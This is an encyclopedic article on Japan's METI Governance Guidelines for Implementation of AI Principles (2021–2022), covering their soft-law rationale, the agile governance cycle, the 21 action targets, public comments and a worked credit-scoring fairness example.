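# METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles (2021–2022)

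## Why Japan chose voluntary guidance for companies, 2019 to July 2021

The *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* (2021) are voluntary guidelines for companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published them on 9 July 2021 and revised them in January 2022. Their core is a list of action targets, which are general statements of what a company should do. They also include fictional examples and checking questions for reference. The guidelines have no legal force, and METI warned that a company could follow them and still break the law. METI called the document "guidelines of guidelines" because much of it compiles codes and checklists already published by others in Japan and abroad.

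The principles in the title are the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a Japanese government council adopted in March 2019. There are seven:

1. human-centric AI
2. education and literacy
3. privacy protection
4. security
5. fair competition
6. fairness, accountability and transparency
7. innovation

The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* are also not binding, and they were never meant as instructions to companies. The 2019 document lists seven values and, under a separate heading, calls for developers and operators to draw up their own "R&D and Utilization Principles". A value such as fairness does not specify which groups of people an engineer should compare, how large a difference between them is tolerable, or who in the company decides.

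The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had already issued draft guidelines on AI research and development in 2017 and guidelines on AI use in August 2019. Both comment on the principles one at a time. METI's advisers later found that companies had trouble translating that kind of commentary into corporate governance, which is organized by departments, procedures and responsible people. They pointed to Singapore's Model Framework as an alternative, since it starts from a company's internal structures and operations and works the principles into them. The think tank CSIS (2025), in its chronology of Japanese AI policy, labels the years from 2020 "From Principle to Practice" and includes METI's 2021 documents in that period.

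### The expert group and its critics

In two strategies, the government had asked ministries to work out a form of AI governance that would serve both "the competitiveness of Japanese industry and increased social acceptance". Serious debate inside government began in June 2020, according to Hitachi's technical journal, Hitachi Hyoron. METI convened an expert group, which published an interim report, *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0*, on 15 January 2021. It provisionally concluded that Japan needed no binding rules across all sectors for the moment and should write non-binding guidelines for companies. A successor group under Toshiya Watanabe, a professor at the University of Tokyo, finished the work.

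A public consultation held in between ran to 13 February and drew 18 submissions from Japan and abroad. METI published the main opinions, without names, alongside its replies in *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2021). Several opinions supported the soft-law approach, meaning official guidance that carries no legal duty or penalty. One commenter hoped that Japan's example would keep a regulation-heavy model from becoming the international trend.

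The electronics industry association JEITA also endorsed non-binding guidance in its *「我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021), but wanted the guidance to be at least as specific as the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. It complained that the interim report never made clear who was supposed to practise AI governance. METI answered that the guidelines would make this clear.

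One dissenting opinion was that METI should drop the guidelines' non-binding status and make them effective. Another was that without concrete indicators a company cannot know whether it has met the principles or moved closer to them, and that companies should accept the burden of whatever measures and restrictions this requires. METI replied that the group would look at ways to make the guidelines more effective after publication. Commenters raised the same objection in the next consultation.

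METI did act on a third complaint. A commenter wrote that consumers worried about discrimination through profiling and that the group, judging by its membership, lacked the consumer's point of view. METI promised to add members who had it, and the final list of 19 includes the heads of two consumer organisations and eight people from companies and consultancies. Another commenter had asked METI to hear from experts on discrimination and members of minorities, but METI mentioned only the wider membership in its reply.

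### The case against a binding law

The final report, METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), came out on the same day as the guidelines. It argues that technology moves faster than legislation, so detailed rules of conduct will miss new risks and obstruct useful products, and that it is better to set goals and let companies find the means. Japan already had goals in the Social Principles, and other countries were converging on similar ones through the OECD and the G20. But there was nothing to connect those goals to daily work. Members of one industry group had tried to turn AI principles into in-house rules and concluded that they needed practical guidelines in between. The report favored voluntary guidelines because binding ones would bring back the harm to innovation that setting goals was supposed to avoid.

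The group compared this with what other governments were doing, above all the European Union. In July 2020 the European Commission had listed its options as soft law, voluntary labelling, binding requirements of three different scopes, or some combination. On 21 April 2021 it proposed a regulation, the draft of what became the AI Act, that divided AI systems into four categories. The regulation would ban systems with unacceptable risk, impose mandatory requirements on high-risk ones and transparency duties on a third category, and leave the rest to voluntary measures. It would enforce the rules through checks before sale, monitoring afterwards and penalties.

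The Japanese group had few objections to the content of the proposed requirements and noted that several matched existing good practice. The rule on risk management, for instance, resembled work under way on an international standard for AI management systems, and the rule on training data resembled a quality guideline from a Japanese research institute. Unlike the standard and the guideline, the proposed requirements would be compulsory. The group also observed that no government had yet adopted a binding law this broad, and that 14 EU member states, including France, had called for soft-law solutions in October 2020.

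METI's group concluded that binding cross-sector requirements were "unnecessary at the moment", citing industry opinion and improving consumer literacy. Neither ground is strong. On literacy, the group relied on a handbook that the Consumer Affairs Agency had released in 2020, but a few pages earlier it had written that literacy alone would not resolve consumers' worries, because consumers also need information from companies. The industry opinions came largely from comments sent to the European Commission, and they were less hostile to law than the group's conclusion suggests. Most respondents liked soft law and none favoured binding rules for all AI, but many accepted regulation of high-risk uses in theory, provided that its scope was set carefully. The response to rules on remote biometric recognition was generally favourable.

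The group made a better argument when it discussed what a law should cover if Japan ever wanted one. It wanted any mandatory rule to apply to particular uses of a technology rather than to the technology itself. Facial recognition on a phone keeps strangers out and the owner can switch it off, but in street cameras it is used on people who never agreed to it, and a rule on the technology would cover both. The group also wanted lawmakers to consider the benefits of a use along with its risks. Even for street cameras, it suggested only that "operational guidelines" might be necessary.

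The group thought existing regulators should keep making the rules for cars and medicine, where they already had long experience of safety. Japan had amended its road traffic and vehicle laws for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions, and under its medical law a doctor remains responsible for the final decision even when AI assists. The group therefore concluded that, for the time being, AI governance should rest mainly on soft law "except for some specific areas".

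The group acknowledged that companies might have no reason to use a voluntary guideline. One remedy it suggested was extra points in government procurement for firms that respect AI principles. It had no firm plan for finding out who used the guidelines, beyond a possible survey. Liability was also unresolved, because Japanese tort law may leave a victim without compensation if nobody can establish whose negligence caused the damage.

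Some evidence already supported the first worry. In February 2021 two METI officials presented the work to a study group of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body. According to JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #9* (2021), the discussion revealed that AI vendors had failed to persuade their clients that risk assessment was necessary, and that the clients were not asking for it. METI hoped that companies would refer to the guidelines in their dealings with each other, but this puts little pressure on vendors if their customers do not ask for risk assessment.

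### Agile governance

The guidelines take their structure from another METI project, a study group on governance in "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's name for a future society in which digital systems and the physical world are closely integrated. The group's second report, *Governance Innovation Ver. 2*, sets out the idea of agile governance. A draft came out on 19 February 2021. The final English text is dated only "July 2021". A footnote in METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022) gives 31 July, but a METI list of related publications gives 30 July, which is probably right. Either way, the final report came out about three weeks after the guidelines, so they must have drawn on the draft or another unfinished version.

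In an interview, Governance Matters' *Governance for Society 5.0*, Hiroki Habuka, the METI official who was the report's lead author, used delivery drones to explain why fixed rules would fail. If tens of thousands of autonomous drones deliver goods, a regulator cannot prescribe the algorithm for each one, and detailed technical standards may soon be out of date. If two drones collide and injure a pedestrian, one algorithm may have been bad, or both may have been sound and the accident came from the way they interacted. In the second case it is hard to name a culprit, and punishing one might not help. METI (2021) makes the general claim that such systems change quickly and are hard to predict, and that the goals of governance shift along with them. A model that fixes both goals and procedures in advance will therefore get both wrong.

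The alternative is a cycle. Any "governing actor" can run it, whether a company, a ministry or a community. METI describes six steps:

1. Analyse conditions and risks. The actor keeps watch on technology, markets and rules, and on the risks that follow from changes in them.
2. Set goals, and review them as conditions change.
3. Design the governance system. This covers the technology and also the organisation and its internal rules. The design should allow for transparency, for the participation of those affected and for remedies when something goes wrong.
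4. Operate the system, monitor it with real-time data where possible, and tell those affected about its goals, risks and results.
5. Evaluate whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, go back to step 3.
6. Analyse conditions and risks again. If they have changed enough, go back to step 2 and revise the goals.

Steps 3 to 5 form the inner loop. Habuka compared it to plan-do-check-act, a management routine in which a firm measures its results against a target and corrects its methods. Step 6 completes the outer loop, in which the target itself can be revised. He gave privacy as an example of a goal that changes. It once meant that nobody was observing you, and has since come to include a right to have others handle your data properly. The outer loop is meant to catch cases where a company passes every inner-loop check against the older meaning but still fails the people whose data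 it holds.

A company that may revise its own goals may also lower them. METI's safeguard is that the company has to explain itself to outsiders, who can object. Habuka's wider scheme also called for laws that prescribe goals, soft law to help companies meet them, and penalties that depend on how well a company governed itself before an accident and how far it cooperated afterwards. The AI guidelines adopted the cycle and the soft law, but they had no goal-setting AI statute behind them because the goals they serve, the Social Principles, are not binding.

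### Whom and what the guidelines cover

METI adapted the OECD's definition of an AI system and narrowed it to machine learning, meaning systems whose behaviour developers derive at least partly from data. The system must be able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The definition covers both the software alone and machines that contain it. METI also encouraged companies to consult the guidelines for other software if it could replace human judgement and its users cannot easily see how it reaches decisions. This would include, for example, a hand-written scoring formula that rejects loan applicants without explanation.

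There are four roles, and one company can hold several of them. The right-hand column applies them to an invented credit-scoring system.

| Role | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system developer | Builds the system, or retrains it, for itself or for others | A software firm that trains the scoring model |
| AI system operator | Runs the system and answers to some extent for its operation or performance | A bank that buys the model and runs it |
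| AI system user | Uses the system without responsibility for operating or maintaining it | A car dealer who looks up scores through the bank's service |
| Data provider | Supplies data for purposes such as training | A firm that sells repayment records |

The line between operator and user depends on responsibility, so a bank that has never written any code is still an operator. Developers, operators and data providers together make up the "AI companies" that the guidelines address, although only some of the action targets apply to data providers, as METI notes in its slides on the guidelines, *AI原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0* (2021). The guidelines do not address users. METI chose to distinguish users by how much they understand about AI rather than by whether they are businesses or consumers.

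The loan applicant in the example holds none of the four roles. People who are judged by a system but do not use it appear in the guidelines only as stakeholders, whose views a company should try to learn before putting the system into full operation.

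## The 21 action targets of Ver. 1.0, July 2021

In METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2021), only the action targets are recommendations. METI wrote that every company whose AI systems could have "a certain level of negative impacts on society" should meet them. The checking questions and practical examples are optional, and companies may adapt them. METI warned that the questions could be too few for some systems and too many for others. In the examples, a fictional company describes how it meets a target.

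There are 14 targets, or 21 with the sub-targets, as METI counts them in its slides. All but two of the 21 (3-1-3 and 4-3) contain the phrase "under the leadership of top management". METI pictures a company with two layers. Top management sets the direction and deals with stakeholders, and an operations layer designs and runs the procedures. In a small firm, the same people may do both. METI asked companies to understand the point of each target rather than follow it rigidly.

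The English text addresses most targets to "companies that develop and operate AI systems". METI intends this phrase to include firms that only develop or only operate them, and several practical examples feature such firms. In the table, "all" means developers, operators and data providers.

| Target | Who | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk analysis** | | |
| 1-1 | Developers, operators | Understand the good and harm AI systems can do, and report it to top management |
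| 1-2 | Developers, operators | Find out how far society accepts such systems, before full launch and again later |
| 1-3 | Developers, operators | Assess their own AI proficiency, or be ready to explain why not |
| **Goals** | | |
| 2-1 | Developers, operators | Consider setting AI governance goals, and be ready to explain if they set none |
| **Design** | | |
| 3-1 | Developers, operators | Make gap analysis a fixed part of their procedures |
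| 3-1-1 | Developers, operators | Use the industry's standard gap analysis, if it has one |
| 3-1-2 | Operators | Tell users about possible gaps and remedies, and give them a contact point |
| 3-1-3 | Data providers, developers | Supply information about data sets (providers); buy from those who do (developers) |
| 3-2 | All | Train managers and staff |
| 3-3 | All | Share operating problems they cannot solve alone |
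| 3-3-1 | All | Keep up with how companies share information |
| 3-3-2 | Developers, operators | Collect news of rules, good practice and incidents, and exchange views |
| 3-4 | All | Reduce the burden of incidents on users |
| 3-4-1 | All | Divide the burden of dealing with uncertainty between companies |
| 3-4-2 | Developers, operators | Consider incident plans and rehearsals |
| **Operation** | | |
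| 4-1 | Developers, operators | Keep records that let them explain how their AI management system is working |
| 4-2 | Operators, with developers' help | Monitor each AI system and record the results |
| 4-3 | Developers, operators | Consider disclosing their AI governance, or be ready to explain why not |
| **Evaluation** | | |
| 5-1 | Developers, operators | Have independent people check the AI management system |
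| 5-2 | Developers, operators | Consider asking outsiders for opinions, or be ready to explain why not |
| **Re-analysis** | | |
| 6-1 | Developers, operators | Repeat 1-1 to 1-3 in good time |

Only six targets apply to data providers, all concerning design: 3-1-3, 3-2, 3-3, 3-3-1, 3-4 and 3-4-1. In the credit-scoring example, the firm that sells repayment records should describe its data, train its staff and share information with the software firm and the bank. METI does not ask it to study its effect on society, adopt a policy or let an independent party check its work.

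### Risk analysis and goals

Under action target 1-1, companies survey the benefits and harms of the general type of system they have in mind. They leave the close study of a particular system to the gap analysis in 3-1. METI recommended learning from past incidents, because developers derive these systems from data and often do not intend the harm that results. Information on such incidents was limited in 2021. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI had released in November 2020, listed more than 1,000 incidents, but METI noted that most reportedly came from initial lists supplied by academics. Companies also had reason not to disclose their own near misses, which can count as intellectual property.

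Under action target 1-2, a company should base its view of social acceptance on the opinions of "potential stakeholders" as well as those of the stakeholders it deals with directly. METI explained in its January 2022 replies to public comments that potential stakeholders are the companies, groups and individuals a system could affect. It left each company to identify them.

AI proficiency, the subject of 1-3, is how ready a company is to develop or operate AI systems. To assess this, the company considers its experience with AI, the number and experience of the staff involved, and their knowledge of the technology and its ethics. It may skip the assessment if it judges the potential harm to be minor. In METI's practical examples, companies use the result to check whether their readiness is proportionate to their systems' potential effects. A company may conclude from the three analyses that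 it should avoid AI, limit itself to uses with minor risks, or go ahead and manage the risks.

The company then considers whether to set AI governance goals, which can be its own AI policy or the Social Principles themselves. A broader policy on data also counts if it covers the Social Principles. A company whose potential for harm is minor may set no goals if it is ready to explain why. METI still thought it "desirable" for such a company to carry out targets 3 to 5 "as needed", but did not explain how. The gap analysis in 3-1 and the independent check in 5-1 measure a company's practices against its goals. A company without goals would have to measure them against the Social Principles instead, which is close to adopting those principles as its goals.

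### Designing the AI management system

More than half of the targets concern the design of the AI management system, which consists of the people, rules and procedures a company uses to pursue its goals.

The central target is gap analysis (3-1). A company checks how far an AI system departs from the goals, and if the gap causes harm, it decides whether the harm is acceptable given its severity, scope and frequency. If not, it reconsiders how it develops or operates the system. These checks should be made at suitable points during design and development, before launch and afterwards. People not directly involved in the project should take part, although METI told a commenter that this did not mean setting up an ethics committee. The target also contains a warning against stopping a project merely because there is a gap.

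Two of the sub-targets concern what companies tell each other and their users. Under 3-1-2, an operator that serves users should give them enough information about possible gaps and what it is doing to address those gaps. In the credit-scoring example, the bank should inform the car dealer, but the target does not extend to the loan applicant being scored.

Under target 3-1-3, a data provider should state where its data came from, how it chose and labelled them, and what limits apply to their use. Developers should obtain data from providers that supply enough of this information, which gives providers a commercial reason to comply. This is the only target under which companies should choose suppliers by how they behave.

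Training (3-2) differs by job. Top management and staff responsible for legal and ethical matters need a general grasp of AI ethics, while those who develop and operate the systems should also study the technology. Data providers' staff need only general knowledge of AI ethics. METI suggested considering outside courses and textbooks.

Under action target 3-3, companies should share problems with an AI system and the information needed to solve them, because the company that notices a fault may not be the one that understands it. A bank might see its scores becoming less accurate without realising that its borrowers no longer resemble the people in the training data. The developer would know what to look for, but does not see the daily results. To protect trade secrets, the companies should agree beforehand on what they will disclose. Departments within a company should also share this information,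 unless a single department does everything itself, from preparing the data to running the system. Under 3-3-1, companies should also keep track of how others share information. At the time, there was no standard format for describing the performance and quality of a trained model.

The most contentious design target is 3-4-1, on uncertainty. The output of a machine-learning system is not always correct. Developers can reduce errors by improving the data, choosing a better model and testing the system, and operators can limit the effects of errors through monitoring. METI wanted companies to divide this work to minimize total harm, normally by contract and according to what each can realistically do.

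JEITA, the electronics industry association, pointed out to METI in September 2021 that contracts also depend on bargaining power. The developer is often the operator's subcontractor. The operator may choose the training data and decide how to use the system, yet still make the developer bear the burden of errors. JEITA asked for wording that called for a proper division of responsibility, taking into account who makes these choices.

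METI replied that its practical examples already covered the operator's responsibilities. In answer to another comment, it said that responsibility for preventing incidents should go to those who can realistically reduce the harm, and that a developer with no part in operation typically cannot. That supports JEITA's view of who should carry the burden. But the practical examples are optional, so a subcontractor can make little use of them in a negotiation.

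Target 3-4-2 is weak. It lists what a company may need to do quickly after an incident, including explaining the incident to users, assessing the damage, helping victims and preventing a recurrence. But the company need only "consider" drawing up a plan and rehearsing it. If it decides against both, METI does not ask it to be ready to explain why, as it does for goals, disclosure and outside opinions.

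### Operation, evaluation and re-analysis

The action targets for operation are mainly about keeping records. Under target 4-1, a company might record its gap analyses so that it can later show outsiders how it has been running its AI management system. Target 4-2 concerns individual AI systems. The English translation misleadingly assigns monitoring and recording to "companies that develop and operate AI systems". In the Japanese original, METI's *AI原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン* (2021), operators are responsible for this work and developers should support them. JEITA asked METI how far this support had to go, since developers might end up doing the monitoring or paying for it. METI answered that it was recommending neither.

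The independent check in 5-1 covers both the design and the operation of the AI management system. When asked who counts as independent, METI said it meant people not directly involved in either. A company could therefore use an employee from another department instead of hiring an outside auditor.

Under action target 5-2, a company need only consider seeking outside opinions. METI named shareholders, business partners, users and experts as possible sources, and added NGOs and labour unions in 2022.

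Under target 6-1, the company repeats targets 1-1 to 1-3, which completes the outer loop of the cycle. METI set no interval and asked only that the repetition be "timely".

### Disclosure and the Corporate Governance Code

METI had no power to enforce the targets, so in 4-3 it looked to investors to put pressure on companies. It asked companies to consider treating information about their AI governance as "non-financial information" under Japan's Corporate Governance Code, and publishing it. (METI's English text says "ranking", a clumsy translation of a Japanese word for placing or classifying.) The code applies to listed companies, but METI asked unlisted ones to consider disclosure too.

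The Tokyo Stock Exchange published its revised *Japan's Corporate Governance Code* (2021) on 11 June 2021, four weeks before METI's guidelines appeared. Under General Principle 3 of the code, companies should go beyond legally required disclosure and provide useful information on matters such as strategy, risk and governance. The principle does not mention AI, but METI reasoned that the risks of a company's AI systems, and how the company handles them, may sometimes fall under these headings.

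The code works on a "comply or explain" basis, meaning a company follows each principle or gives its reasons for not doing so, and investors are supposed to use its answers. According to Glass Lewis' *Revisions to Japan's Corporate Governance Code Associated with 2022 Market Structure Review* (2021), Japan's Financial Services Agency revised a companion document on the same day to help institutional investors and companies apply the code and its counterpart for investors in this way. If AI governance became part of discussions between investors and companies, shareholders could ask questions that METI had no power to make companies answer.

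METI had little evidence that investors would ask about AI governance. Some companies it interviewed while preparing the guidelines had received inquiries on the subject from European institutional investors, but METI did not report how many. It also cited Hermes EOS, which represents institutional investors in talks with companies and had called on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to show leadership in responsible AI. In one practical example, a fictional listed company has put off a strong public message from its management because AI does not yet affect its medium- to long-term profits. It reconsiders when an investor's questionnaire includes a question on AI ethics. METI hoped investor pressure would work this way on real companies.

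One commenter objected to the link itself, arguing that the code and the AI guidelines call for disclosure for different purposes and that METI should not treat AI governance as "non-financial information" without making that difference clear. METI replied that AI governance could fall under the code's wording on strategy, risk and governance at some companies, and that it was not asking every company to disclose it. The link therefore applies only to companies that consider AI important enough to tell their shareholders about it.

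### Declining and explaining

Four targets, 1-3 (proficiency), 2-1 (goals), 4-3 (disclosure) and 5-2 (outside opinions), let a company decline what METI recommends if it is ready to explain why. The only reason METI mentions for the first two is that the potential harm is minor, while for the other two the company may give any reason.

This approach can work sensibly, as in one practical example for 2-1. A company new to AI handles only systems with minor risks and sets no goals, but it records its discussion and plans to reconsider if it expands into riskier uses. In a less reassuring example, a developer sells AI systems to businesses that use them only in their own operations. It decides that it need not consult consumers or ethics experts, on the grounds that its products have no direct connection with consumer safety or discrimination. That may be true of a system that forecasts demand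 for spare parts, but a recruitment tool used only within a business can still discriminate against applicants.

The four targets resemble "comply or explain", but they demand less. Under the rules in JPX's *Revisions to Securities Listing Regulations* (2026), listed companies that do not follow the corporate governance code must explain why in a prescribed report. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Japan’s Corporate Governance Code* (2026) rejects superficial, boiler-plate explanations and calls for ones tailored to the company. Even so, the exchange notes complaints that Japanese companies' non-financial information is "often boiler-plate and lacking in detail". METI created neither a prescribed report nor a standard for explanations. JDLA's account of the February 2021 session with METI officials used the more demanding phrase "comply and explain", and suggested that better disclosure systems could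 give companies an incentive to take part.

Three of METI's replies to comments make clear how little it expected:

- **Comment 10** asked whether the final decision on disclosure lay with the company. METI confirmed that it did. The guidelines encourage companies to consider disclosure and do not compel it.
- **Comment 29** concerned companies that skip the proficiency assessment. The commenter asked whether they should publish their reasons or merely have them ready, and how much explanation would be enough. METI answered that they should be able to give reasons when a stakeholder asks, but did not describe what a sufficient explanation would contain.
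- **Comment 31** asked for examples of cases in which a company could convincingly call the potential harm "minor". METI gave none. Technology and social acceptance change quickly, it argued, and companies have the information they need to respond, so each should judge from its own analysis of conditions and risks.

METI's argument is a fair reason to let companies judge first. But METI wrote fictional examples for every target, and its argument gives no reason why it could not also have written one showing where minor harm ends.

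Relying on stakeholders to ask is also difficult because they have to know there is something to ask about. Anyone can see that a company has published no AI policy, but AI proficiency is assessed internally, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company has made an assessment or decided not to.

The order of the steps makes it harder to catch a wrong judgement about harm. One commenter wanted companies to consider the likelihood of harm as well as its severity when deciding whether to set goals. METI answered that goals are a matter of basic policy and that concrete risk analysis comes later, under action target 3-1. A company therefore decides whether harm is minor before it has examined any particular system closely, and if it sets no goals, it has to carry out the later steps only "as needed".

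Suppose a firm sells software that assigns shifts to shop workers. It makes a general survey, concludes that little can go wrong, sets no goals and does no gap analysis. If the software gives parents fewer hours than other staff, the firm has skipped the step most likely to reveal the problem. It may not find out until it repeats the survey under action target 6-1 or the workers complain.

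## Practical examples and the gap analysis: how a company would apply the guidelines

The firm with the shift-planning software skipped the gap analysis. Under action target 3-1, a company finds where an AI system falls short of the company's AI governance goals and assesses the effects. It judges whether any harm is acceptable based on the harm's severity, scope and frequency, and rethinks the system if the harm is unacceptable.

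A company may therefore find a gap and change nothing, either because the gap does no harm or because the harm is tolerable. METI regards a gap as a starting point for improvement, not as a reason in itself to stop a project. A company can still abandon a system whose harm it cannot reduce, but METI does not list this outcome under the target, and none of the five fictional companies that illustrate the target cancels a project.

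Elsewhere in the guidelines, METI writes that harm should stay at levels "acceptable to stakeholders", but under this target the company itself judges what is acceptable. The safeguard is that people from outside the project take part, though they can be colleagues from another department.

### How the fictional companies do it

The first company is small, and its chief technology officer knows every project. The officer derives a list of viewpoints from the Social Principles and tells the developers to look for gaps under each one, assess the effects and report early. The officer then reassesses the effects at a meeting with staff from outside development. If the group finds unacceptable harm, it looks for a better way to provide the system.

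This is quick and cheap but depends heavily on one person, who also leads the technical work. METI shows some awareness of this risk in an example for target 4-1, where the experts at a similar firm tend to assume they have met the targets without checking the details. That firm attaches a gap-analysis checklist to its progress reports so that the technology chief can question them.

A large company with many business units has an AI Ethics Review Committee instead, and requires every project to go through it. The members do not work on the projects they review. They draw up checklists from the company's AI policy, apply them to each project and advise the team to reconsider if they find unacceptable harm. The team reports back, and if its report raises doubts, the AI governance officer who heads the committee takes the matter up with the executive in charge of the project. METI does not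 mention a power to block a project.

The company does not yet allow a simpler check for systems whose effects are clearly minor, because it has too little experience of gap analysis. It would otherwise accept one, since the project staff probably understand those effects best.

The third company is a contractor that develops AI systems to order. Its contracts make the operator responsible for accidents during operation unless the contractor is at fault. Near the end of one project, it noticed a risk in how the client would operate the system. It advised a redesign and had to pay part of the cost. Since then it has carried out its own gap analysis early and shared it with clients, and negotiations have gone more smoothly.

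This is METI's most persuasive example, because the contractor acts out of self-interest. Its contracts dealt with accidents but did not protect it from the cost of finding a risk late. Real contractors may have more trouble persuading their clients. The AI vendors discussed at the JDLA session in February 2021 had failed to convince theirs that risk assessment was necessary, and METI does not explain how the contractor in its example succeeded.

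An operator also needs to understand the AI systems that others develop for it. In an example for target 1-3, a company outsources the development of its AI systems and provides them to its own users. It regarded itself as "merely an AI system operator" and ignored its AI proficiency until complaints began to rise. The systems were not working as it had expected, and it traced the problem to poor communication with the developer, which resulted from its own lack of the necessary knowledge. It now assesses its proficiency regularly, using parts of a guide that the Japan Business Federation wrote mainly for developers.

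### The questions in Appendix 2

The examples describe who does the analysis. For its content, METI provides Appendix 2, an optional list of questions about individual AI systems. By METI's count, it has 43 items, illustrated by 136 specific questions. They fall under five perspectives:

- context (7 items)
- overall design (10)
- data (7)
- model and system (6)
- operation and monitoring (13)

A company decides for itself which systems to analyse, although METI wants it to pick out those where a gap could do great harm.

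Fairness comes up under all five perspectives:

| Item | Who answers | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 E (context) | Developer and operator | Whether similar systems have caused unfairness, and whether there are reports of bias against some potential users. "Where possible", the developer also selects a measure of fairness and assesses what range society would accept |
| 1-2 E (design) | Developer | Whether the development team is as diverse as possible, whether there is a warning for results outside the range, and whether the operator and users know that such results may occur |
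| 2-1 G (data) | Developer | Whether data that faithfully reflect the real world would also reproduce its discrimination. The developer should avoid such data even if the data set becomes less realistic |
| 2-2 C (model) | Developer | How far the results change when the developer varies personal attributes one by one, and whether the results would entrench discrimination. The developer discusses this with the operator and, if appropriate, measures fairness |
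| 3 E (operation) | Operator | Whether it understands the developer's warnings and precautions and, if not, has asked for help |

The developer hands over a warning function and a set of precautions, and the operator's job is to understand them. Under 3 E, the operator has no say in the measure of fairness or the acceptable range. Its best opportunity to influence them comes earlier, when the developer discusses the results with it under 2-2 C. This division of labour is odd for a bank that buys a credit-scoring model, because the software supplier chooses the measure of fairness even though the bank sets the lending policy and has to deal with the applicants.

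The operator also has to watch for changes after launch. In an example for target 4-2, a company has no employee who can read the system's code. The system's developer explains that accuracy and fairness may suffer if the real users differ from those assumed during development. The company asks the developer for automatic logs of the important inputs and outputs, and for training in how to monitor them.

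In lending, a company that follows the list's cross-references from item 1.1 E will miss the two items that most clearly protect loan applicants. Item 1.1 E concerns bias against "potential users", and in the credit-scoring example the user is the car dealer, not the applicant. The items on data and models do cover applicants, because they refer more broadly to discrimination based on "certain social attributes". But METI's cross-references lead from 1.1 E only to 1-2 E and 3 E.

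### An invented lending example

In this hypothetical example, which does not come from METI, a lender uses an AI system to decide on loan applications. The lender and the system's developer have agreed to measure fairness by comparing approval rates, which should differ by no more than 5 percentage points between two groups of applicants. The system approves 62% of the first group and 53% of the second.

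The difference is 9 percentage points, which is 4 over the limit. To assess the effect, the lender converts the difference into a number of applicants. The second group has 400 applicants a month. At 53%, the system approves 212 of them, and at 62% it would approve 248, or 36 more. The system did not necessarily refuse those 36 people wrongly, since some of them might have been unable to repay.

Next, the lender judges the harm. Severity depends on how a refusal affects someone who may have nowhere else to borrow. The scope is 36 approvals among 400 applicants, and the problem recurs every month. METI names these factors but does not say how to weigh them against each other.

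If the lender finds the harm unacceptable, it might correct unrepresentative training data or have staff review borderline refusals. It could meet its limit by approving 57% of the second group, or 16 more people a month. It could also meet the limit by cutting the first group's approval rate to 58%, which would give the second group no extra loans. METI's procedure does not rule out the second option, though a colleague from outside the project might object to it.

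The guidelines, which are voluntary, set out an order for the lender's work, give it a reason to involve outsiders, and call for it to keep records and continue monitoring. They don't specify how to measure fairness or what limit to apply, and the verdict depends on both.

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, describe several fairness measures in use. One divides the approval rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the favoured group. In their simplified account of US law, a result below 0.8 amounts to discrimination. The lender's result is 53 ÷ 62, or about 0.85, so its system would pass this test despite failing the 5-point limit.

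Equality of opportunity, by contrast, compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. Suppose that 62% of the first group and 53% of the second would repay, and that the system approves exactly those people. It then treats reliable borrowers in both groups alike, but the groups' overall approval rates still differ by 9 points. The lender cannot calculate this measure directly, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

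Asking the public does not settle how to measure fairness either. Nakao and colleagues held workshops with 12 people in Japan, Britain and the United States who had applied for loans. The participants often judged fairness by acceptance rates, but they also wanted to compare similar applicants who had received different decisions, and they worried that the system might use attributes such as gender. METI cites research by Fujitsu in which ideas of fair loan screening differed between the same three countries. METI concluded that Japanese companies should make their practices better known abroad so that international standards take them into account, but it did not suggest a fairness measure for Japanese lenders.

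The lender also has to choose the period over which it measures approval rates. The second group has only 400 applicants a month, so chance alone can easily move its monthly approval rate by several points, and does so by more than 5 points in about one month in twenty. If the lender applied its limit to each month separately, it would get some false alarms.

METI could hardly have fixed one number for every AI system in Japan, but it could have shown how a company might choose a measure and defend its limit. The relevant question in MIC's *チェックリスト* (2024), a checklist for the guidelines that replaced METI's, is whether bias that companies cannot avoid is acceptable, and it doesn't include a number either.

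### Complaints that the text is too abstract

Many of the public comments that METI answered in January 2022 asked for more concrete guidance, among them these four:

| Comment | Request | METI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | An explanation or examples of "potential stakeholders", whom companies find hard to identify | Systems differ by field and use, so the companies that develop or operate them are better placed to identify these people |
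| 26 | More examples of how to judge "social acceptance" | Companies should form an overall judgement from published surveys and reports, some of which discuss particular fields |
| 32 | Examples of "socially sensitive areas" | The guidelines apply across sectors, and METI has not analysed in detail how sensitive each field is |
| 34 | An example of agile governance in a field such as cars, because the idea is too general and abstract to put into practice | The guidelines apply across sectors, and METI avoids specific examples so as not to favour particular fields |

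The reply to comment 34 has some merit. If METI had published a lending example with a 5-point limit, companies in other fields might have copied the number without asking whether it suited them. But METI could have avoided favouring one field by giving examples from several. Fujitsu did this in a casebook on AI ethics, which applies one assessment method to chatbots, recruitment, police facial recognition, loan screening, fruit grading and other uses. METI also did not keep strictly to its own rule, since it used the example of a translation system when another commenter asked who counts as an operator and who as a user.

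The lack of examples is hardest on small companies. In another practical example for target 3-1, a small developer discusses projects in socially sensitive areas with its chief legal officer. It identifies these areas by reading specialist journals and studying what leading companies do. Because METI named no such areas in its reply to comment 32, every small developer has to do this research itself, and many will not have a chief legal officer to help.

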